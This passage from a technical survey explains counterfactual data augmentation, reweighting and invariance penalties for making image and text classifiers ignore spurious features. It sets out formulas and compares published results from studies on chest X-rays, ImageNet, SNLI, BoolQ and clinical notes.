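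To separate signs of disease from signs of sex, the generator also needs training examples that break the correlation between them, such as healthy women. At a bias level of 1, every man in the training data was healthy and every woman had effusion. AUROC was close to chance, at 50.3% without augmentation, 51.8% with the best sampled images and 52.7% with causal counterfactuals.

The causal diagram hardly affected overall accuracy. Across all settings, accuracy averaged 81.7% with causal counterfactuals, 81.5% with undirected ones and 79.8% with deterministic ones, which hold everything else fixed. The diagram made more difference to unintended changes. After an edit to effusion, a separate program's estimate of the patient's age was off by an average of 9.7 years with undirected editing, 3.8 with causal editing and 3.5 with deterministic editing. Deterministic counterfactuals did at least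 as well as causal ones on scans from another collection, where the AUROC gap between the best and worst age groups was 6.2 points with deterministic counterfactuals, 6.7 with causal ones and 7.7 with undirected ones.

Causal editing loses its advantage when the diagram is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the arrows in the diagram in an experiment with coloured digits, where they knew the true relations. Causal editing then did about as badly as the worse of the other two methods in each comparison.

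### Masking what the network relies on

Someone who can't name a spurious feature can instead hide whatever the network currently relies on. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with subset-selected counterfactual augmentation (SS-CA). For a picture of a goose, the program picks a similar class, such as coot, and divides the picture into regions. It repeatedly selects the region whose removal most favours "coot" over "goose", and stops when the prediction changes or after a set number of steps. It then replaces the selected regions with a mixture of their blurred, low-detail and average-colour versions and keeps the label "goose".

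The program uses the new picture only if masking lowers the network's confidence in the correct class without changing its prediction. This filter removes pictures in which nothing recognisable is left. But if a network recognises cows entirely by grass, hiding the grass may change its prediction, and the filter would then reject the picture that could be most useful for training it.

The table shows accuracy in percent, without and with SS-CA, for three networks trained on ImageNet.

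| Network | ImageNet | Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | Sketches (ImageNet-S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 71.4 → 77.1 | 31.6 → 49.7 | 33.9 → 38.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.0 → 81.5 | 37.1 → 40.8 | 25.1 → 26.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.0 → 78.9 | 36.8 → 38.4 | 25.7 → 26.8 |

The 18-point gain for CLIP needs independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues trained only its last layer, with a very low learning rate, so the ordinary classifier may have stopped well short of its best accuracy. The other two networks, which they trained in full, gained 3.7 and 1.6 points on artistic renditions. Most of CLIP's gain came from the mixed filling of masked regions, since choosing the regions by the new search raised accuracy on renditions only from 31.6% to 34.8%.

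Training with SS-CA takes 1.54 times as long as ordinary training. Unlike a background swap, SS-CA hides robust features, such as a goose's neck, as well as spurious ones. It therefore teaches a network to use more of the available evidence, some of which may be spurious.

### Checks before training

The two rules for a cow show how much a faulty edit matters. Suppose an editor is meant to turn a cow on grass into either a camel on grass, labelled "camel", or a cow on sand, labelled "cow". The last column shows how each outcome affects the odds in favour of the shape rule.

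| What the editor changed | Label-flipping edit, labelled "camel" | Label-preserving edit, labelled "cow" | Odds of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended feature | Camel on grass | Cow on sand | Multiplied by 19 |
| Nothing | Cow on grass | Cow on grass | Unchanged |
| Both features | Camel on sand | Camel on sand | Unchanged |
| Only the other feature | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Divided by 19 |

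An edit that changes nothing, or too much, doesn't help the model and sometimes adds a mislabeled example. An edit to the wrong feature cancels the effect of a good one. A generator that has learned the shortcut could easily make this mistake, for instance by adding grass when asked to add a cow.

People can check whether the new labels are right by labelling a sample of the edits without seeing the intended answers. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, since 41 errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 51%. At the rate Kaushik and colleagues paid, having three people label each of 100 edits would cost $45.

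One can check whether anything else changed by measuring the properties that should have stayed fixed, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with age. When they edited lung size, the effusion status wrongly changed in about 31% of scans, even with causal editing. For text, edit distance gives a rough indication. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.16 for the human edits and 0.51 for CORE, so CORE rewrote far more of each review. Another test is to train a classifier to tell edited examples from originals. BERT did this with 77.3% accuracy on the human-revised reviews, compared with 50% for guessing, so the edits had left traces that a network could learn to use.

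Varied edits matter because a network may learn only the kinds of edit it has seen. Dixit and colleagues measured variety partly by scoring the word overlap between each edit and its original. That score can't detect repetition across the dataset, since a program could rewrite every review heavily but in the same way. Counting types of edit is more informative. Among roughly 9,500 inference pairs, GPT-3 without retrieval used negation 1,400 times, and CORE used it 691 times.

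Finally, one should count how often the edits fail. In the chest X-rays, a separate classifier found the wrong effusion status in 6% to 7% of the scans in which the program had set it, though some of these may be the classifier's own errors. The classifier can also rely on the same shortcut that the edits are meant to remove. If it recognises animals by their background, it would accept a cow on sand as a camel and reject a camel on grass. It therefore needs training data in which the shortcut does not predict the label. Ibrahim and colleagues could create such data for their coloured digits, but it is seldom available for real photographs or scans.

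## Training a classifier to ignore a feature

Suppose each patient record in a training set includes a hospital code, 0 or 1, that matches the diagnosis (0 for healthy, 1 for diseased) in 90% of records. A classifier trained on these records becomes more accurate by using the code. Now suppose we add a copy of every record with the code flipped and the diagnosis unchanged (a label-preserving edit). The code matches the diagnosis in 10% of the copies, so it matches in 50% of the combined data and no longer helps predict the diagnosis.

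Suppose the two diagnoses are equally common and the code is unrelated to the symptoms among patients with the same diagnosis. If a patient's symptoms alone give a 70% chance of disease but the code is 0, the best classifier trained on the original records multiplies the odds of 7/3 by 1/9 and gives disease a probability of 0.21. The best classifier trained with the copies added ignores the code and gives 0.70.

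This works only if the flips take effect. A field in a database is easy to change, but a hospital's mark on an X-ray may remain visible after editing. If only 70% of the flips take effect, the code still matches the diagnosis in 34% of the copies and in 62% of the combined data. The code is then less predictive than before, but the classifier still uses it and gives the same patient a probability of 0.59. Counting each copy 2.5 times would bring agreement back to 50%, but choosing that weight requires knowing how often the edits fail.

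### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal definition of what such training should achieve. Let Z be the feature to ignore, and let X(z) be the input that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z',$$

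apart from cases with probability zero. The definition applies to each input separately, so it isn't enough for the average prediction to stay the same. It also doesn't require accuracy, since a program that calls every patient healthy is invariant to everything. The aim is therefore an invariant classifier with a low error rate.

Training on edited copies moves a classifier towards ignoring a feature under several assumptions. The most basic is that the edit leaves the correct label unchanged. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under this assumption, augmentation is equivalent to an intervention on the process that generates the inputs. Augmentation reduces the bias from hidden common causes if the edits also act along spurious features. Rotating a photograph of a cow on grass does not meet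 this second condition, because it preserves the label but leaves cows associated with grass.

The edits must also change nothing else that matters, and they must cover the values that Z will take in use. A network trained with codes 0 and 1 could still respond to the code of a third hospital. Finally, the network has to generalise from the edited training records to new ones, because the training loss doesn't constrain how it responds to a changed code on records unlike those it was trained on.

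### Using the edited examples

The simplest method adds the edited examples to the ordinary training loss. If Z has K possible values and there are N training examples, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{z=1}^{K}\ell\bigl(f(x_i(z)),\,y_i\bigr),$$

where x_i(z) is example i edited to have value z, and ℓ is the loss on one prediction. One of the K versions is the original.

Another method adds a penalty for differences within a pair. If x_i′ is the edited copy of x_i and f gives the probability of disease, the loss is

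$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr)+\lambda\bigl(f(x_i)-f(x_i')\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

If the model predicted 0.95 for one version of a record and 0.60 for the other, the penalty would add 0.1225λ to the loss, whatever the diagnosis. Since the penalty doesn't use the label, it can also be applied to unlabelled records. It also handles ineffective edits better than the ordinary loss does. In the hospital example, the 30% of copies with an unchanged code add nothing to the penalty, but in the ordinary loss they are further evidence that the code is useful. The penalty is wrong for pairs in which the edit flips the label, because their predictions should differ.

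A pair penalty can also do harm if the feature really does affect the label. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, warn that methods which sort features strictly into spurious and non-spurious can impose the wrong invariance. They first estimate each feature's average causal effect on the label, τ, and then use the penalty

$$\bigl(f(x_i)-f(x_i')-\tau\bigr)^2 .$$

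For a spurious feature, τ is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary pair penalty. If treatment at hospital 1 instead of hospital 0 truly raised the risk of infection by five percentage points, the penalty would push the two predictions to differ by 0.05. The estimate of τ may be poor, especially when the feature and the label are highly correlated. But Kumar and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, the method needs only the correct ranking of the features' effects.

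### When no edited examples exist

Sometimes nobody can produce good edits, but the training data include the value of Z. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant classifier must satisfy a condition testable on unedited data. The condition depends on how the data were generated.

In the causal setting, the input determines the label. For example, shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful, and Z might be the review's sentiment. In the anti-causal setting, the label determines the input. For example, a film reviewer's opinion determines what the review says, and Z might be the film's genre. Medical scans are usually anti-causal too, because the disease produces the visible signs.

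In either setting, Z and the label can be associated without either causing the other. They may have a common cause, which is called confounding. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and more generous with helpfulness votes. The association can also come from selection. If a dataset contains only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, genre will predict the rating in that dataset.

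| Setting | Condition that an invariant classifier satisfies |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Predictions are independent of Z among examples with the same label |
| Causal, with confounding but no selection | Predictions are independent of Z overall |
| Causal, with selection but no confounding | Predictions are independent of Z among examples with the same label |

The last row also requires the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that, given Z and the part of the input that Z doesn't affect, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label.

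Enforcing the wrong condition can make a classifier much less accurate. Suppose the two hospitals in the example are the same size, and 90% of patients at one and 10% at the other have the disease. A classifier that diagnoses everyone correctly satisfies the anti-causal condition, because it finds the disease in every diseased patient at both hospitals. But it violates the overall condition, because it predicts disease nine times as often at one hospital as at the other. A classifier forced to predict disease equally often at both could be right for at most 60% of these patients.

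A penalty based on the anti-causal condition can also discourage the classifier from using a legitimate feature. Suppose clear writing makes a review more helpful, and book reviews are more positive and more often voted helpful regardless of how clear they are. Among the reviews voted helpful, the badly written ones will tend to be about books and therefore positive. Clarity and sentiment are then associated within that group, even if they are unrelated overall, so the penalty would discourage the classifier from using clarity.

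To enforce either condition, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions P and Q:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

Here a and a′ are independent draws from P, b and b′ are independent draws from Q, and k measures similarity. With the RBF kernel that Veitch and colleagues use for k, the distance is zero only if the distributions are the same. For a feature with two values, the penalty for the overall condition is

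$$\mathrm{MMD}\bigl(P(f(X)\mid Z=0),\;P(f(X)\mid Z=1)\bigr),$$

and the penalty for the condition within each label is

$$\sum_{y}\mathrm{MMD}\bigl(P(f(X)\mid Z=0,Y=y),\;P(f(X)\mid Z=1,Y=y)\bigr).$$

The program estimates the penalty on each small batch of training examples. The classifier needs no record of Z once training is over.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT. In one experiment, on an anti-causal problem, they added meaningless endings to common words such as "the" in clothing reviews, so that the endings correlated with the star rating. Swapping the endings changed as few as 1.4% of the predictions with the within-label penalty and 2.8% with the overall penalty, but making the overall penalty strong enough to help lowered accuracy.

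In another anti-causal task, the classifier predicted whether a product had a "Clothing" tag, and Z was the review's sentiment. The overall penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives. On natural language inference, where words such as "not" are a spurious sign of contradiction, the within-label penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, but the overall penalty did no better than ordinary training. When the within-label penalty was too strong, the classifier gave the same answer to every input, and its accuracy on the worst group fell to zero.

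### What invariance guarantees on new data

Veitch and colleagues also consider shifts in which the confounding or the selection changes but the causal relations and the overall proportions of the labels stay the same. They prove that, under such a shift, the invariant classifier with the lowest loss on the training distribution also has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier on the new one. This holds for any anti-causal problem of the kind they describe. In the causal setting, the association must also be purely spurious, and there can't be both selection and confounding. If there is confounding, its effect on the label must add to the effect of the input.

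The theorem compares invariant classifiers only with one another, and a classifier that isn't invariant may be better on every distribution. Suppose the only input is an alarm that rings only when a patient has the disease and is at hospital 1. An invariant classifier has to ignore the alarm, because moving a diseased patient to hospital 0 would silence it. But a ringing alarm proves that the patient has the disease, however patients are distributed between the hospitals. Veitch and colleagues show that if the association is purely spurious and no value of Z occurs with only one label, the best invariant classifier has the lowest possible worst-case loss over the shifts that the theorem covers, so no other classifier can be better on all of them.

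Their experiments with product reviews fit the theorem. They trained classifiers on data in which sentiment matched the label in 30% of reviews, then raised that share in the test data. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell steeply, and on the helpfulness task it was below chance when the share reached 80%. Classifiers trained with the right penalty did better on the shifted data but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

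The assumptions are hard to meet with medical data. The guarantee doesn't cover a new hospital where the disease is rarer. The causal diagrams also leave out anything that affects both Z and the useful part of the input. If one hospital treats older patients, for example, their scans will differ for reasons unrelated to the hospital. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is too conservative in such cases and removes useful information.

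### Independence does not establish invariance

The independence condition is necessary but not sufficient for a classifier to be invariant. Suppose a classifier outputs the binary hospital code as its prediction for patients with even record numbers and flips the code for those with odd ones. If record numbers are unrelated to everything else, the classifier predicts disease half the time at each hospital, both overall and among patients with the same diagnosis. It therefore passes both independence tests, even though changing a patient's hospital code always changes the prediction.

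Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, analyse this problem for a binary feature and a binary outcome. If the outcome is independent of the feature and equals 0 in a share p of cases, the share of cases that would keep the same outcome after a change in the feature is

$$1-2p+2q,$$

where q is the share whose outcome is 0 whichever value the feature takes. The data reveal p but not q, which can lie anywhere from max(0, 2p − 1) to p. For p = 0.5, the share of unchanged outcomes can be anything from 0 to 100%. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of independence conditions puts any lower limit on the degree of invariance.

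A classifier's accuracy limits how much its predictions can depend on the code. If a prediction changes when the code is flipped, it must be wrong under one of the two codes. So if the classifier would be wrong for 10% of patients under each code, flipping the code can change at most 20% of its predictions. Independence tests are therefore least informative about classifiers with high error rates.

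Fawkes and Evans also prove that when all the variables are discrete, the invariant functions in almost every causal model are those that use only variables unaffected by Z. (The exceptions would have probability zero if one drew the model's parameters at random from a continuous distribution.) If Z affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant. It is therefore important to know which parts of the input the feature affects, and an independence penalty can't identify them. Good edited pairs are more useful for checking a classifier, because one can compare its predictions on the two versions.

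### A linear model of label-flipping edits

Label-flipping edits would also reduce agreement to 50% in the hospital example if someone rewrote every record to fit the opposite diagnosis but left the code unchanged. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur et al., 2020) uses a small linear model to explain why models rely on spurious features and how such edits help.

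In their causal version, a hidden variable u influences both a causal feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂, but only x₁ influences the label:

$$x_1=bu+e_1,\qquad x_2=cu+e_2,\qquad y=ax_1+e_y .$$

The e terms are independent Gaussian noise. If x₁ is measured exactly, linear regression gives it a weight of a and gives x₂ a weight of zero. The result changes if the regression sees x₁ only with measurement noise of variance s². With a, b and c equal to 1 and all the other variances equal to 1, the weights become

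$$\beta_1=\frac{3}{3+2s^2},\qquad \beta_2=\frac{s^2}{3+2s^2}.$$

The spurious feature now gets some weight because it contains information about u, and therefore about the true value of x₁. The table shows the consequences for s² = 1. The last column gives the error if the sign of c changes, so that x₂ tends to fall when x₁ rises.

| Training data | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Mean squared error, ID | Mean squared error, reversed link |
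|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x₁ measured exactly | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Original, x₁ measured with noise | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.92 |
| x₁ set independently of x₂, measured with noise | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Setting x₁ independently of x₂ removes the weight on the spurious feature even though the measurement is still noisy. This change slightly raises the error on in-distribution data but lowers it after the shift. Kaushik and colleagues argue that revising reviews has a similar effect, because it makes the opinion independent of the background words. The words contain no measurement noise, but a network's imperfect representation of them may act like noise. In the anti-causal version of the model, the spurious feature gets some weight even without measurement noise, because x₁ alone doesn't fully reveal the label.

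Under this model, if the words that people edit correspond to x₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should hurt OOD accuracy especially, while replacing the other words should hurt it less or even help. Kaushik and colleagues tested this on texts in which people had either edited or highlighted the words that determined the label. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after replacing all the marked words or all the others. The OOD tests are Yelp reviews for the film-review classifiers and sentence pairs from other genres for the inference classifier.

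| Classifier and training texts | Marked words replaced: ID | Marked words replaced: OOD | Other words replaced: ID | Other words replaced: OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, edited film reviews | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, edited film reviews | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| Linear, highlighted film reviews | −11 | −16.9 | −17.3 | −14.6 |
| Longformer, highlighted film reviews | −14 | −26.4 | −17.3 | +3.9 |
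| BERT, inference | −19.7 | −22.3 | −6.2 | −4.8 |

In every row, replacing the marked words lowered out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy more than replacing the others. For the film reviews, this was true even though the marked words were the smaller part of the text. The inference result is weaker evidence, because Kaushik and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, and in these pairs the marked words often outnumbered the rest. The stronger prediction, that noise in the other words would improve OOD accuracy, held in only two of the five rows. The pattern did not appear when a program chose the words using a network's attention or gradients, which suggests that the human choices contained extra information.

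Kaushik and colleagues also compared human revisions with the output of four programs for reversing a review's sentiment. BERT reached 83.3% accuracy on Amazon reviews when trained with the human revisions. When trained with the programs' output, it reached between 61.8% and 78.4%, less than when trained on an equal number of unedited reviews. Those programs predate large language models, and the later GPT-3 edits matched or beat human edits on several test sets.

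Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative because real text doesn't divide neatly into a causal and a spurious variable. They also note that a spurious feature can remain useful after a shift. For example, a link between genre and opinion in book reviews may hold for audiobooks but not for kitchen appliances. Editors may also leave some useful words unchanged. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) examines why out-of-distribution results have been mixed.

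### Augmentation compared with reweighting

Someone who knows the spurious feature could give more weight to the examples that break the correlation instead of editing examples. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches. Its main example is clinical notes. Certain caregivers tend to see patients with certain conditions, so a classifier can learn to recognise a caregiver's writing style instead of the signs of disease.

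Reweighting multiplies the loss on example i by

$$w_i=\frac{P(y_i)\,P(z_i)}{P(y_i,z_i)},$$

where z_i is the caregiver, or the code in the hospital example. With 90% agreement, each record whose code matches the diagnosis gets a weight of 0.56 and each exception gets a weight of 5. The weighted data then have 50% agreement. However, the 100 exceptions among 1,000 records carry half the total weight, so the result depends heavily on those few patients. With 99% agreement, only ten exceptions remain, with a weight of 50 each. With 100% agreement, reweighting is impossible.

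Feder and colleagues express this difference as upper limits on the error rate on balanced data, where the feature and the label are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, that error exceeds the weighted training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{d_\infty\ln(1/\delta)}{N},$$

where d₂ is the mean squared weight and d_∞ is the largest weight. (Their printed definition of these quantities swaps the two distributions; the definition here follows the theorem on which they rely.) For augmentation, the corresponding limit is

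$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{z}D_z+r .$$

D_z measures how far the examples edited to have value z are from real examples with that value, and r is another term, which is zero if the edits are perfect. The correlation between the feature and the label doesn't appear in this formula. But collecting more data doesn't reduce D_z, so augmentation with faulty edits can leave a bias that reweighting would eventually remove.

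For 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the limit for reweighting is 0.14 with 90% agreement and 0.54 with 99%. The limit for augmentation is 0.05 in both cases if every flip takes effect, and at least 0.20 if only 70% do. Augmentation with faulty edits therefore has a worse limit than reweighting at 90% agreement but a better one at 99%. These are upper limits, so they don't predict the actual errors. Feder and colleagues found in a simulation that augmentation beat reweighting under strong correlation, even when the edits moved the spurious features only about a fifth of the intended distance on average.

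They edited the clinical notes as vector representations of the text. They took a patient's earlier progress note and added the change from progress note to discharge summary for a similar patient whose summary had a different author. This assumes that the recorded medications and laboratory results account for how patients are assigned to caregivers, and that similar patients' notes would change in the same way. For restaurant reviews, they asked GPT-4 to rewrite each review in the style of a matched one.

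The clinical classifiers were trained on notes from a Boston hospital's intensive care units and tested on records from other sources. In identifying medical conditions, augmentation raised out-of-distribution precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8, and it did better than reweighting, the MMD penalty and two other methods for learning robust features. It did not improve results on in-distribution data.

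The table shows results for two other tasks. One was to find demographic information left in notes after names and other identifiers were removed, scored by F1. The other was to predict whether a restaurant review was favourable, scored by accuracy, with and without a spurious correlation between the rating and whether the review mentioned food. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Clinical notes: ID | Clinical notes: OOD | Reviews: no added correlation | Reviews: spurious correlation |
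|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.3 | 66.9 | 85 | 64 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 | 84 | 68 |
| Reweighting with MMD penalty | 79.8 | 69.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Augmentation without matching | 80.4 | 66.5 | 80 | 62 |
| Augmentation with matching | 79.7 | 71.9 | 84 | 75 |

Generating more text without matching did not help under shift, so the gains come from what the edits change, not just from having more examples. The advantage over reweighting is 7 points on the reviews but only 1.9 points on the clinical notes. The comparison with unmatched augmentation on the reviews isn't quite fair, because the matched method added 2,537 reviews and the unmatched one added 1,000. The clinical tests also can't isolate the effect of writing style, since the new records differ from the training notes in their patients and institutions as well as their authors.

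## What counterfactual data have achieved and where they fall short

Adding edited examples also makes the training set larger, so a fair test compares them with an equal number of new, unedited examples. In this comparison, the film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues paid workers to rewrite helped more than unedited reviews. On harder language tasks, two studies from 2020 found a smaller benefit or none.

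### Edited examples compared with new ones

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa for natural language inference on three training sets based on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs about everyday scenes. The first set had 1,700 original pairs, the second added revisions collected by Kaushik and colleagues for a total of 8,300 pairs, and the third had 8,300 original pairs. They tested out-of-distribution performance on MNLI, whose premises come from ten other sources of text.

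Adding the revisions to the 1,700 original pairs improved accuracy on MNLI, but using 8,300 original pairs did just as well. This may be because the revisions add less variety. A minimal edit repeats most of the original sentence, so the set with revisions had about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the 8,300 original pairs.

Huang and colleagues also tested the networks on MNLI pairs with "and false is not true" added to every hypothesis. The addition doesn't change the correct label, but networks often treat negation as a sign of contradiction. The network trained with revisions did worse on these pairs than the other two, so the extra data hurt performance here.

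Cost matters too, because a budget may buy more edits than new examples. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. They asked workers to reverse the answer to a question by adding or removing at most four words. Let r be the cost of an edited question divided by the cost of a new one. A group with one new question and c − 1 edits of it then costs 1 + (c − 1)r, so a budget of b new questions pays for

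$$\frac{bc}{1+(c-1)r}$$

questions in all. With b = 1,500 and groups of four, that is 1,500 questions at r = 1, about 2,140 at r = 0.6 and 3,000 at r = 1/3.

At r = 0.6, the networks trained on edited questions were 9% more robust to small changes and generalised 4.5% better to questions from another dataset. The 4.5% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 260 test questions. At r = 1, edited questions were about as useful as new ones on two of the three test sets.

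The two studies therefore agree that an edit is roughly as useful as a new example, but they differ mainly on how much it costs. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and estimated $0.60 for a new one, so the cost ratio r is about 1/3. Huang and colleagues assume from earlier work that workers take about as long to edit an inference pair as to write one. If so, r is close to 1 and paying for edits has no clear advantage.

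### Robust features that nobody edits

In theory, edits should help more than this, because they remove the link between the label and every feature the editor leaves unchanged. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He show that this is also a weakness, because editors usually leave some robust features unchanged too.

Their argument uses a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and an example consists of robust features x_r and spurious features x_s:

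$$x_r=y\mu_r+e_r,\qquad x_s=y\mu_s+e_s .$$

Each component of the noise terms e has variance 1. Suppose the vectors μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, so the two kinds of feature are equally informative in training. Linear regression on unlimited data then gives the weights μ_r/3 and μ_s/3, whereas an invariant classifier has weights μ_r/2 and zero.

A label-flipping edit moves an example's robust features by −2yμ_r, towards the average of the opposite class. If the edits move all the robust features, the spurious ones appear equally often with both labels, so the regression recovers the invariant classifier exactly.

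Now suppose the edits move only some of the robust features. The rest then also appear equally often with both labels, so the regression gives them a weight of zero, just as it does the spurious ones. Let μ₁ be the part of μ_r that belongs to the edited features, and let a be its squared length, which lies between 0 and 1. The regression's weights on the edited features are μ₁/(1 + a).

Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared difference from the invariant classifier's output, on test data in which the spurious features are unrelated to the label. Without augmentation, this error is 1/6. With incomplete edits, it is

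$$\frac12-\frac{a}{1+a}=\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)} .$$

At a = 0.25, augmentation raises the error from 0.167 to 0.30. The two errors are equal at a = 0.5, so augmentation helps only if the edits cover more than half of the robust signal, measured this way.

The paper itself puts the break-even point at 0.767, because of a mistake in its appendix. The expanded squared difference includes the average product of the edited and unedited robust features. The appendix sets this product to zero, but both groups of features follow the label, so they are correlated. The mistake replaces 2a/(1 + a) with a and gives an error of 0.45 instead of 0.30 at a = 0.25. The paper's main conclusion still holds, since edits that cover too little can be worse than none.

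Classification accuracy, which does not require the disputed term, confirms the lower break-even point and shows that the conclusion depends on the distribution shift.

| Training data | Accuracy: spurious features unrelated to the label | Accuracy: spurious link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Edits with a = 0.25 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Edits with a = 0.5 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Edits of all robust features | 84.1% | 84.1% |

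Narrow edits do harm if the spurious link merely disappears, because the network loses useful features and avoids only a mild problem, but even narrow edits are a large improvement if the link reverses.

### Narrow edits in real data

An editor can usually flip the label of a real sentence in several ways. Suppose a premise says that a woman's two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis says that two children are eating something. One editor might change "eating" to "drinking", while another might change "two" to "three". A network trained only on edits like the first may learn to compare verbs and ignore numbers.

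To test this, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI revisions by type of edit. Each training set had 700 original pairs and 700 revisions of one type, and the baseline had an equal number of unedited pairs. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy in percent on four types of edit.

| Training pairs | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed | Quantity changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
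| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 | 69.9 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 | 66.3 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 | 71.3 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points and lowered it on negations by 14.3. The size of that loss is uncertain because the negation test set has only 80 examples, but repeating the experiment with other subsets of the data also showed a loss, this time of 9 points. Training on phrase replacements lowered accuracy on the other categories much less, probably because this broad category includes many of the changes found in them.

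The loss nearly disappeared when edits made up a smaller share of the data. With 7,000 pairs, of which 10% were edits, the network trained with insertions and the unedited baseline both scored 77.3% on negations. The networks trained on each of the three edited sets also scored slightly higher than the baseline across all types combined. On BoolQ, where 683 of the 9,427 training questions were edits, word replacements raised accuracy on every type tested, including changes of quantity (from 61.0% to 70.8%). Narrow edits are therefore riskiest when they make up a large share of a small dataset.

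With the number of SNLI pairs fixed at 1,400, covering more types of edits also raised accuracy on MNLI, which includes kinds of text not found in SNLI. But collecting more edits from the same workers did not keep adding variety. Edited data gave higher accuracy on MNLI than the same amount of unedited data up to about 2,000 pairs, and lower accuracy beyond that. This may be why Huang and colleagues, who used 8,300 pairs, found no benefit.

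Better pretraining also reduced the value of the edits. In the comparison of two pretrained models, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edited data and 59.7% with unedited data. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with unedited data. RoBERTa may already have learned from ordinary examples what the edits were meant to add.

The edits also strengthened two known shortcuts. Workers often turned a hypothesis into a contradiction by adding a negation, so hypotheses with words like "not" were contradictions even more often than before. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with unedited data to 55.7% with edited data. On the test that adds "and false is not true", it fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

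The other shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever most words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. Among pairs with more than 90% overlap, the share of entailments rose after editing. It is unclear whether this increase affected the classifiers, because those trained with and without edits both scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Guessing the context of an example

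Label-preserving edits can be incomplete too, because an editor has to imagine how the input would have looked if the spurious feature had been different. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) analyses an editor who guesses the most likely context of an input and ignores the others.

In their example, a classifier predicts whether a product review is helpful and should ignore whether the reviewer likes the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and use a positive tone for products they like and a negative tone for products they dislike. The rest are sarcastic and use a positive tone for products they dislike and a neutral tone for products they like.

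If a helpful review has a positive tone and there is a 90% chance that its writer likes the product, the editor assumes the writer does and produces a negative version. The classifier learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike. But a sarcastic writer who disliked the product would have written a neutral review had they liked it. The editor never produces this version, so the edited data do not constrain how the classifier responds to a neutral tone.

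Mouli and colleagues prove that the full set of contexts would also impose any invariance that guessing imposes, though guessing sometimes imposes less. In the example, this gap exists only if the training data lack neutral reviews. Only sarcastic writers who like the product write neutral reviews, so an editor who knew the rules could turn a neutral review into a positive one and supply the missing connection.

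As a remedy, the paper proposes showing editors several likely contexts, or drawing a context at random according to its probability. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often human editors guess, or how much guessing reduces accuracy.

### Using more than the edited words

One way to address these problems is to collect more varied edits. Joshi and He suggest masking different parts of a sentence, letting a language model fill the gaps, and paying people only to label the results. Dixit and colleagues' retrieval method had a similar aim, but many of its labels were wrong. Huang and colleagues propose having experts tell workers which shortcuts to target, which requires knowing the shortcuts in advance.

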